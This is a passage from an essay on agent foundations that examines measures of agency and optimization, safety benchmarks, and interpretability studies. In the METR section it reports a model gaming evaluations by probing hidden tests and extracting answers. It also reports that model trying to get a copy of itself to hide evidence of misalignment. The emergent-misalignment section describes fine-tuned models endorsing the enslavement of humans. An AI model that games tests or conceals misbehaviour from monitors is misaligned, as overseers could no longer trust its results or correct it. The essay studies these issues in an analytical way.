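Some of the disagreement is harmless. Flint wanted a category that included trees, which have no mind or central controller, so the fact that his definition also includes a ball is not an objection to it. Optimization is also a broader idea than agency. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says that optimization needs only an ordering of states, while an agent also needs to know how much better one state is than another to choose between gambles.

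The disagreement about the chess table is more serious because it bears on AI safety. The table's moves are as good as those of a player who understands the game, so methods based only on moves treat the two alike. But only the player would look for a new way to win if the rules changed. A developer who wants to know whether an AI system will find a way around a new obstacle therefore needs the causal test, or something like it.

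### Six reasonable demands

The researchers behind *Towards Measures of Optimisation* hoped to do for optimization what Shannon did for information. In August 2023 they listed the properties they wanted in a measure of how much an action optimizes for a given utility function, which is a numerical scale of how good each outcome is:

- Small changes in probabilities or utilities cause only small changes in the score.
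- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
- An action that leaves expected utility (the average, weighted by probability) unchanged scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- If someone picks one of two actions at random, the score is the average of the two, weighted by their chances.

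They needed the second and third properties because the scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. They then proved that any measure with all six properties is just expected utility on a particular scale. Such a measure would add little to expected utility itself, and they took this as fairly strong evidence that one of the six properties must be dropped.

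Yudkowsky's measure lacks several of these properties. Suppose prizes of $0, $3 and $4 are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees $3 scores log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. A coin flip between $0 and $4 scores half of 0 plus half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits, although it pays a dollar less on average. Garrabrant suggested instead giving up the property that a gamble's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. His score is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would give a result at least as good.

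The theorem shows that a particular list of demands is too strong, which leaves open whether optimization can be defined some other way. In the discussion that followed, a reader questioned the demand that higher expected utility should mean a higher score. Someone who robs a stranger at gunpoint and gets away may have done something harder than someone who takes a menial job, even if the job pays more. "Optimization" can refer to either of two different quantities, how difficult an outcome is to reach or how much someone wants it.

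### Markets without a goal

Economists have long known that a group of people who each have consistent preferences may not behave like one person with consistent preferences. On AXRP, Wentworth says he ran into this when he tried to find a financial market's utility function. He had in mind theorems implying that anything that trades and can't be drained of money must be maximizing expected utility. Good markets are very hard to drain of money, so by these theorems they should have a utility function, but in general they don't.

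A market can lack a utility function over its total holdings, as an example with two traders shows. Ann always keeps two-thirds of her wealth in Apple shares and a third in Google, and Bob does the reverse. Together they hold 150 shares of each. If they are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If Ann owns four-fifths of the wealth, an Apple share is worth one and a half Google shares, and as her share of the wealth approaches 100%, the rate approaches two. The total holdings are the same throughout, so no utility function of those totals can predict which trades the market will accept. The prediction also requires knowing how wealth is divided between the traders, which depends on the market's history.

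Wentworth concludes that the theorems rely on an unstated assumption that preferences don't depend on the path by which a system reached its current state. He considers a mismatch between real systems and the mathematics of ideal agents a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong. Soares disagreed that this is evidence against ordinary agents, arguing that a market can have preferences about who holds what even if it has none about the totals. Wentworth answered that such a market would still turn down sure gains. If one trade leaves Ann slightly worse off and the next leaves Bob slightly worse off, the market refuses both, even when the two trades together would yield enough to make both people better off. Soares replied that clever traders would accept both trades and share the profit, though they would need some idea of a fair split, which their utility functions don't supply.

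Wentworth conceded some of this, but he pointed out that organs in a body don't make side deals, and neither do many traders. So Soares may be right about very capable systems while existing ones are more like markets. It matters for alignment which kind a trained network resembles, because someone who assumes it has one utility function may be looking for a function that doesn't exist.

### Frames of reference

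*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. To call something an agent, people have to draw a boundary around it, decide which events count as its own actions, and rule out trivial goals such as a table's "goal" of standing where it is. Each choice can change whether the system counts as an agent, as with the thermostat and the firm that designs it.

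Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes how scientific fields differ over the agency of a slime mould, a single-celled organism without a brain. A slime mould can find the shortest path through a maze to food, and finds another if someone cuts the first. Control theorists model it as a set of feedback loops, with minimal agency and no memory beyond its current state. Developmental biologists see cells making decisions towards a goal. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an agent, because it has no working memory and no representation of the maze. Hallgren thinks each of these models succeeds at some predictions and that none is simply wrong.

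A concept can depend on a frame and still be exact. A passenger walking through a train has one exact speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and physicists have a rule for converting between them. But a researcher who knows MacDermott and colleagues' agency score for a chess table can't work out from it what the causal test would show, because the two methods use different information. Without a way to relate the two methods, people using different definitions of agency may not know whether they disagree about the system or only about the word.

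### Realism about rationality

In 2018 Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" for the attitude that intelligence has a simple and powerful general theory. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like fitness in biology. Momentum is mass times velocity for every ordinary moving object. Fitness is also useful, but biologists have to decide what to count. An animal with two surviving offspring has done better than one whose ten offspring starved, and a worker bee with no offspring can still spread its genes by helping its relatives. Ngo suspects that intelligence is more like fitness. Christiano expects good reasoning to turn out to be messy in its details, which leads to a similar view. If he is right, a short definition could be correct about idealized agents but leave out most of what determines how real agents behave.

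Kosoy believes that agency has a simple mathematical theory, as probability and computational complexity do. Her best guess at its outline includes an account of how an agent can have goals about the world and not only about its own sensory data. She judges a candidate theory by whether it is simple, whether it has the properties one would naturally want, and whether people can prove substantial theorems with it. She asks anyone who thinks many other theories would do as well to name one, so that she can explain why it is worse. By her criteria, a definition that led to deep theorems should be preferred even if it went against people's intuitions about some borderline cases, such as the thermostat.

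Wentworth argues that agency can be defined mathematically because intuitions about it already work well. The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by tracking whether the concentration is rising. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, which helps them understand a cell with thousands of genes. However, their equations contain only chemical reactions and feedback loops, and nobody knows how to derive the bacterium's goals and picture of the world from them. Wentworth thinks that if something is "understandable intuitively, it's going to be understandable mathematically".

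That doesn't follow, because people understand jokes and friendships intuitively and no one has a useful mathematics of either. The biologists' success is still evidence that the word "goal" describes something about the cell, so it is reasonable to look for the mathematics. Existing definitions have been tested only on a small scale. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out that Orseau and colleagues tested theirs only in small grid worlds, and MacDermott and colleagues describe their own experiments as small in scale. A definition that predicted how large trained networks behave in new situations would be much better evidence for Kosoy and Wentworth's view than agreement about thermostats.

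### Demski's middle position

Demski does not believe in a true rationality, but he can consistently hope that people will become less confused. The coast of Britain measures about 2,800 km with a 100 km ruler and about 3,400 km with a 50 km ruler, because the shorter ruler follows more of the bays. The coast has no single true length, but two surveyors who understand why their figures differ are no longer confused, and they can agree on a ruler that suits their purpose.

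If agency is like this, the conflicting results in the table needn't show that the concepts are hopeless. Working out why the chess table passes one test and fails another would be deconfusion even if no single definition were accepted. Demski's position is also easier to defend than realism about rationality, because it doesn't depend on a theory that nobody has found. But it makes success harder to recognize, because Kosoy can point to a theorem, while someone who claims only to be less confused has to show that the new understanding helps to predict or build something.

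### Exact definitions or better ones

Rice and Manheim judge a theory's precision by how much people can build on it, so an exact formula can still be imprecise by their standard. MacDermott and colleagues' measure unambiguously gives the mouse 0.19, but nobody has shown how to use such a number to guarantee anything about a system that contains many mice, or about one that can rewrite its own code.

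How precise the argument requires these concepts to be depends on what people want to do with them. A rough idea of goals may be enough for a warning. Deciding what to test takes a more precise idea, but not one that covers every case. The firm with the travel assistant could test whether the assistant would change its methods if it found a stranger's unprotected account, without first deciding whether a thermostat is an agent.

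The demands on a measure are highest when developers use it as a training target or a safety certificate. Suppose they tried to prevent dangerous goals by training an assistant to score low on goal-directedness for every goal on a list. Training would favour any goal they left off the list. This is Goodhart's law again, and to avoid it the developers would need something close to a True Name, including a principled way to decide which goals belong on the list. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible if developers plan to certify a powerful system with a single measure than if they plan to use many imperfect tests.

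Existing definitions are further from serving as a certificate than their formulas make them look, because each requires someone to supply part of the answer first, by ranking the outcomes, choosing the rival explanations, or labelling which variables might be decisions. MacDermott and colleagues criticize *Discovering Agents* for requiring people to sort the variables into ordinary ones and rules by hand, but their own method also needs someone to pick out the candidate decisions. That is easy in an example with a mouse and a piece of cheese, but nobody has identified which parameters represent a decision in a network with billions of them.

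## Whether experiments without the right concepts measure the wrong things

Conflicting definitions of a goal would be acceptable if experiments eventually showed which one to use. According to premise 4, they won't, because a measure built on a confused concept can improve while what people care about does not, and nothing in the data will reveal this.

Suppose the firm with the travel assistant measures "alignment" by asking the assistant what a good assistant would do in a hundred awkward situations, including one where it finds a stranger's unprotected account. Each new version answers more questions correctly, so the firm reports that its assistant is becoming better aligned. But the questions test what the assistant knows about good behaviour, and the firm wanted to learn what it will do when it finds such an account. Adding more questions would make the score more precise without revealing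 the mistake.

Nobody disputes that experiments without the right concepts can measure the wrong things, but people disagree about how researchers discover the error. If ordinary methods, such as comparing a measure with others or reading what the system did, usually expose a bad measure, then researchers can correct their experiments without better concepts, and premise 4 is false. Supporting the premise requires cases in which only a better concept would have exposed the fault.

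### Soares and Wentworth on what the field studies

Soares makes the broadest version of the complaint in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects the kind of sudden leap in abilities that Pope disputes, and he doubts that whatever made a system behave well would survive it. He thinks nobody knows how to keep a system pursuing a chosen goal through such a change, even a goal as simple as making diamonds. In a companion essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, he writes that figuring out how to aim such a system at all seems harder to him than deciding where to aim it.

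By that standard, most alignment research seems beside the point to Soares. He writes that many newcomers study "some local phenomenon of modern systems" and call it alignment. They may then convince themselves that alignment is easy, because training a language model to answer moral questions is no harder than training it to explain jokes. Most of the essay consists of imaginary conversations with other researchers, and Soares warns that he is probably misunderstanding their proposals. The essay states his view more than it shows that the view is correct.

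It also contains a real exchange with the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, who was experimenting on image classifiers. In his training pictures, the text always matched the facial expression, so a classifier could learn to rely on either one. It was then given pictures where the two conflicted, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. Armstrong wanted the classifier to detect that its labels had two possible explanations and ask a person which was intended. He saw this as a small version of the general problem of updating a system's goals as its model of the world becomes more detailed.

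Soares thought the method was worth having but did not see what it had to do with making a powerful system pursue a chosen goal. Bensinger compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. More pictures wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about whether the classifier has the same problem as the powerful system. Premise 4 is somewhat persuasive here. But Armstrong turned to experiments after many years of work, having concluded that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, at least temporarily. He said that practical experiments had already taught his team more about the problem, though he had not yet published most of those insights.

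Wentworth suggests how a whole field could end up studying the wrong things. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he retells the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park and looks under a streetlight because the light is better there. He imagines two new researchers. Alice works for a few months on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, realizes she has no way to approach the problem, and moves to another field. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and produces some small results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters.

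Wentworth assumes that Bob's problem is the wrong one and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He notes that under his model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. So the model is a reason not to treat a steady flow of results as evidence of progress, but it isn't evidence that the results are worthless. It also applies to theorists, since a mathematician who proves a theorem every few months has results to show funders too.

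One reviewer of the essay thought that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible choice of solvable problems, and said he was wrong about the technical background of the scholars at MATS. Another found his description insightful but thought people with good research taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

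### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

The charge that researchers measure the wrong things is easier to assess for particular measures. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether tests of AI safety measure anything besides a model's general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score based on twelve tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation in the test scores. They then compared how each safety test and the ability score ranked the models, on a scale where 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation and −100 percent means the reverse order.

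| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Whether people can supervise models on hard reading tasks | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33% |
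| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82 percent. Because around half of the safety tests tracked ability closely, a company could train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The models they tested are now old, but their method would work on new ones.

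One of their cases shows exactly the fault that premise 4 describes. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For answers that a model gives with confidence c and gets right with frequency p, the score is

$$(p - c)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

Suppose one model is 60 percent sure of its answers and right 60 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. A second model is 99 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time. It is overconfident, but it scores about 0.10 because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Across the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. When they measured calibration alone, as a root-mean-square error, the correlation fell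 to 20 percent.

A correlation was enough to find all of this, without a theory of agency. Wentworth could still point out that the repair depended on an exact concept. Statisticians already had a precise definition of calibration, which let Ren and colleagues separate the part of the score they wanted from the part they didn't, but "aligned" has no such definition.

The method can show that a safety test is measuring ability, but only because researchers already have good measures of ability. If a test measured some other irrelevant thing that no one had thought of, its correlation with ability could be low and the test would look fine. Even a test that assigned scores at random would pass. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good.

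Ren and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for machine-learning research. For most areas, they list arguments for and against working on them, and they find that these arguments predict the measurements poorly. For example, the same argument for studying resistance to attacks applies to ANLI, an older test whose scores have an 82 percent correlation with ability, and to GCG, whose correlation is −28 percent. This is good evidence against trusting verbal arguments to predict which tests will track ability. But Soares had made a similar point about moral questions in 2022, when he wrote that training a model to answer them was as easy as training it to explain jokes, meaning that good answers reveal little about alignment. The result for ETHICS two years later fits that remark well, although he hadn't predicted any numbers.

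### A time horizon with three values

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests would check. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

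The result depends on how one scores those attempts. Under METR's usual rule, which treats them as failures, the time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Treating them as successes puts it above 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then have no data, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Instead, it used other test results shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

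The evaluators could see the cheating by checking how the model reached its results, so again they didn't need a theory of agency. Tasks that are harder to exploit would fix some of the problem, and METR thinks the wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat. But more data can't settle which scoring rule is right, because each measures something different. Counting cheating as failure makes a model that could have done the work honestly look as though it couldn't, while counting it as success treats getting past the grader as doing the work. An employer who wants reliable software and a security team that fears a break-in would want different scores. They need to distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which people can do without an exact definition of a goal.

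OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, since the same monitoring would probably catch worse ones. However, if future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI would see fewer incidents whether the models became safer or got better at hiding misbehaviour. METR thinks evaluators can't tell which has happened by testing a finished model, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

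This is much closer to what premise 4 requires than the benchmarks are, because the data would look the same in the good case and the bad one. METR recognized the danger without a formal theory, but recognizing it and being able to rule it out are different things. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review was for confidential information and did not change its conclusions.)

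### An experiment that forced a new concept

The best evidence against premise 4 is an experiment that changed how researchers think about misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. In some, the model said that AI systems should enslave humans. The original model never gave misaligned answers to those questions.

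The effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, disappeared when the users in the training examples said they wanted the insecure code for a class on computer security, although the code was just as insecure. So the code alone can't explain the effect, which seems to depend on the examples implying that the assistant harms people who trust it.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains in its survey of the subject that models with emergent misalignment can still refuse directly harmful requests while giving worse answers to broad, open-ended questions. The training's effect therefore differs from that of a successful jailbreak, which undoes a model's habit of refusing harmful requests. Refusing such requests and being aligned are different properties, and a developer who measured only refusals would have missed the change. Contrary to premise 4, an experiment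 exposed a confused concept.

Later experiments reproduced the effect without training on code. Researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports, and models from all three families became broadly misaligned. Even a tiny change to the network can be enough. In one version, the researchers changed only one weight matrix, by adding the outer product of two vectors to it.

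Researchers are now trying to explain why the narrow lesson spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They tried several training schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Other researchers, however, have taught the narrow task alone by penalizing changes in the model's other answers. One reading is that a narrow solution exists but ordinary training tends not to find it.

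Zhang and colleagues also found that, before the harmful training, the network's internal activity as it read each question partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The harmful training shifted the network's activity in similar ways on the training examples and on the test questions. This work has made the question of how training shapes a model's behaviour much more specific, though it does not amount to a theory of goals.

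A defender of premise 4 can reply that Betley's group noticed the problem because the models said alarming things openly. The group still judged the models by their written answers, so a model that had acquired bad aims but kept giving pleasant answers would have scored well. The experiments also don't show whether a model that praises enslaving people is pursuing a goal or only writing in the style of a villain. To find out, researchers would have to say what counts as pursuing a goal, which is part of the work of agent foundations. Because the experiments corrected one confusion but not this deeper one, they support a weaker version of premise 4, on which experiments can repair concepts when the resulting failures are visible.

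### The case for starting with experiments

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay by someone very worried about the problem, argues that basically all progress in deep learning came from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuitions, and very little from sophisticated theory. The essay predicts that people will align AGI in the same way, and for that reason is sceptical even of Christiano's mathematical research.

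The history is accurate, but it may not transfer to alignment. Researchers improving a language model's capabilities have a measure that works, since a model that predicts the next word better is usually more useful. Crude tricks are enough when people can quickly tell which ones help. Alignment researchers would need a similarly good measure, and premise 4 concerns whether they can have one without better concepts.

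Other arguments for experiments rely less on history, including Christiano's hopes for trial and error on toy models and Shah's point about levels of inference. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2022 that findings about smaller models often carry over surprisingly far, even though larger models acquire new and unexpected abilities. Anthropic has defended its experimental approach by arguing that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, so people need to study very capable models to see them.

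Anthropic's argument partly supports the other side, because if the worst problems appear only near human level, experiments on weaker systems can't reveal them. Soares thinks the important change could come even later, and that earlier results might not hold after it. He describes an objection from another researcher, Vivek Hebbar, though he says he may be describing it poorly. The objection is that if developers had a training score that perfectly measured what they want, each training step that made the system more capable would also teach it a little more about what to aim for, so ability and alignment would grow together. Soares answers that many of the gains may not come from training. Most of what modern people can do comes from culture and textbooks, not from changes in their genes, and a system could likewise build up abilities that no training score had shaped.

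If he is right, results on today's systems would hold for as long as training remained the main source of ability. Developers could monitor this by measuring how much of a system's ability comes from its own notes, tools and discoveries after training, and could trust earlier safety results less as that share grows.

Soares also says that his view doesn't predict much more advance evidence than people already had in 2022. Several years of well-behaved models therefore wouldn't refute it, but good results can't count in its favour either. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR are at least some evidence of the kind he did not expect. Experimenters can now study them, though he could say that they come from systems that have not yet made the leap he fears.

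### How agent foundations would learn that it was wrong

Experimenters can reply that if an experiment can succeed without bringing alignment closer, so can a series of theorems. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* prompted a long discussion of this in 2025 because he wrote that he had never thought to himself "what I need now is to run an experiment".

Altair doesn't run experiments because the powerful agents he studies don't exist yet. Building them just to learn from them would be too dangerous, and he thinks existing models don't display what he wants to understand. He also thinks he already has enough data. He compares his work to the theory of computation, where Alan Turing worked out what computers could and couldn't do without running into problems that experiments would have solved. People also designed the first general-purpose programming languages before they built a computer that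 could run them. Altair accepts that experiments on existing models are useful to researchers who ask how to interpret those models or how they are dangerous.

Altair wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Commenters pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a question in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement is provable, and that its use for building machines came later. Altair said he wasn't confident of his version. The correction makes Turing a better example of theory coming before machines, but a worse example of someone looking for a theory because the world needed it.

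One critic replied that Altair does have agents to study, since humans are generally intelligent and partly agentic, and AI models are easy to test. If a theory of agency doesn't help us understand either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful systems. The critic thought it would be especially useful to learn which aspects of a mind the theory describes well and which it doesn't, and that takes observation. The critic also warned against reasoning from famous successes, because people remember the mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't, and because computation may be an unusually easy idea to make precise.

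Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thinking has produced some of science's best ideas. For example, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger predicted that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", a regular structure without simple repetition, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded because scientists then tested and corrected them, and discarded many. That seems right, but Altair is at an earlier stage.

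Altair then narrowed his claim, saying he hadn't meant "experiments" to include every contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for concrete ways to apply it. He doesn't have such a theory yet, so there is "not really anything to check". He had been working for a little over three years and would not be surprised to need a few more.

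Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists find hard to test because its distinctive predictions concern energies far beyond any experiment. The commenter thought agent foundations similarly avoids testing by reasoning about idealized superintelligent systems. Altair said this misdescribed his aim, which is a theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Asked for examples, a different researcher said he had predicted that language models would be fairly good at continuing sequences produced by random computer programs, even though no one had trained them to do so. In his prediction, shorter programs were more likely, which is the same kind of weighting AIXI uses. Later results seemed to support the prediction.

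The prediction is evidence that such theory can apply to existing models. But the researcher called the connection very loose, and the result concerns how a system predicts, not what it pursues. A comparable result in the study of goals would be a definition that lets researchers predict in advance which narrow training tasks will produce broad misalignment.

Commenters disagreed about what kind of theory to expect. One thought that agency might resemble the study of complex systems, where mathematics explains some patterns but people must observe the rest, and gave Kleiber's law as an example. The law is that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power of three quarters, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists had measured this long before Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the geometry of the networks that carry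 supplies around the body, so the theorists knew what to explain. Ngo, by contrast, said that he had changed his mind dramatically and now held something very close to the realism about rationality that he had criticized in 2018.

Agent foundations researchers can find some of their mistakes through mathematics. For example, the proof that no interesting measure of optimization can satisfy all six reasonable demands showed them that they had asked for too much. But a proof can't show that a consistent definition describes the systems people are building. Altair says that check can come only once there is a theory to check, which he thought might take several more years. Until then, the people doing the work are the ones judging whether it is on the right track.

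## Whether interpretability can find a system's goals without a theory of goals

Altair has no theory to check yet, but other researchers already look for goals inside trained networks. Interpretability researchers explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal computation, so they might be able to find a system's goals even when its behaviour doesn't reveal them. According to premise 2, people can check a system's aims only with concepts that keep working under strong optimization. If interpretability researchers can find goals using the rough concepts they have now, that part of the premise is wrong.

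### What the tools produce

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. The parameters stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. Most interpretability tools read or alter activations.

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts one concept from a network's activations. To test whether a layer encodes the direction of the cheese in a maze, a researcher runs the network on thousands of mazes, labels each set of activations "left" or "right", and fits a list of weights for each label. The probe scores a label by multiplying each activation by that label's weight and adding the results. If the activations are 2 and −1, and the weights are 1 and 0.5 for "left" and −0.5 and 1 for "right", the scores are 1.5 and −2. The softmax function converts these scores to a 97 percent probability of "left". The probe can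 only give probabilities for the labels the researcher chose.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Its output is a list of active patterns and their strengths. People then have to name the patterns, usually by looking at the inputs that activate them most.

Activation steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a pattern to its activations while it runs. Other causal interventions delete some activations or replace them with activations from a different input. These experiments can show that the network uses a piece of information, whereas a probe may find information that has no effect on what the network does.

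None of these tools outputs a goal. If the firm with the travel assistant trained a probe to detect whether an account belongs to a stranger, the probe might work very well. But an assistant that avoids strangers' accounts needs that information, and so does one that looks for them, so deleting it would change the behaviour of both. The firm would still have to decide what further finding would justify calling something the assistant's goal.

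### A mouse and a corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play simple video games for rewards in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. A mouse that learns to go there might want the cheese or the corner. Or it might have a set of habits tied to particular situations, such as heading up and right by default and turning towards cheese that is close. All three would earn the same reward in training.

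To test this, Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, and the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They saw the same thing in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the character generally ran past it to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

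Success rates can hide the problem. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Coins often lie on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can get them without aiming for them, and the difference between the two agents may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level would collect them anywhere. The maze took more variation, and the mouse kept relying on the corner until the area where cheese could appear was quite large. Langosco and colleagues left open which stand-in goals a system is most likely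 to learn.

Their training method also gave them an obvious place to look for the system's goal. It trains an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward lies ahead. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. This suggests that the agent wants to reach the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

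Langosco and colleagues did have a formal definition to work with, adapted from Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, and they tested it in a small grid world. The definition gave a policy that reliably went to the wrong place a 99.99 percent probability of being an agent, and one that got stuck 7 percent. They say the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments, and they call for a better understanding of agency, citing Demski and Garrabrant's work on embedded agents.

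### What looking inside the maze network added

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these mice in detail. During its training, the cheese had been somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They first tested its behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at a junction. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so it wasn't always heading for the cheese or always for the corner. Three distances in each maze predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps.

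They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of the grids, the high values appeared where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these grids, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the junction in 40 percent of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

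The researchers could redirect the mouse by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this worked less well for spots far from the path to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found.

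Watching the mouse could not have given them this control or shown them which parts of the network were responsible. But the 11 grids they call goal representations might represent only a belief about where the cheese is, not a goal. In another experiment, they recorded the network's activations with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese, and they report that this was often equivalent to stopping the network from perceiving it. That could leave a goal intact, just as a hungry person who doesn't know there is food in the next room won't go there but is still hungry.

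Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, which is hard to distinguish from having a set of habits tied to particular situations. One difference might be that a mouse with a goal would find another way to the cheese if its moves started to have different effects. This is close to the causal test for agents. Looking for activations that track the cheese doesn't show how the mouse would adapt. Researchers have to decide that adapting is what separates a goal from a habit before they know to test for it.

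### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model for simulating moves. To test whether the network planned, they first specified that planning would require it to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it did.

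They then guessed two concepts that such a network might use for each square of the 8 by 8 board. The first was the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the second was the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". The network keeps 32 activations for each square, and probes with only 160 weights each predicted both concepts from these activations far better than similar probes did from the board itself.

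When the researchers drew the results as arrows, they saw connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network sometimes abandoned a route that was blocked. To see whether the network was improving its plans, they made the player stand still for five steps before moving. The longer the player waited, the better the arrows matched its later actions.

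To test whether the plans affected the player's behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" pattern to the squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the player took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, against 28 to 34 percent when they added random patterns. In tests with boxes, the player pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent of attempts, against 4 to 32 percent with random patterns.

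This is good evidence that the network plans. Bush and colleagues needed a definition of planning to look for it, but they call theirs pragmatic, and it was good enough to test. That counts against the idea that researchers need a True Name to find anything agent-like in a network.

But they already knew the player's goal, and their edits didn't change it, since the player still solved the level by a worse route. If the goal had been unknown, the arrows might have revealed it, because the places where the planned routes end are good candidates for the goal. That method depends on knowing which concepts to probe for. In Sokoban, people can get them from the board, but nobody has a comparable guide for a language model that writes software or answers email.

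### Searching for a planted goal

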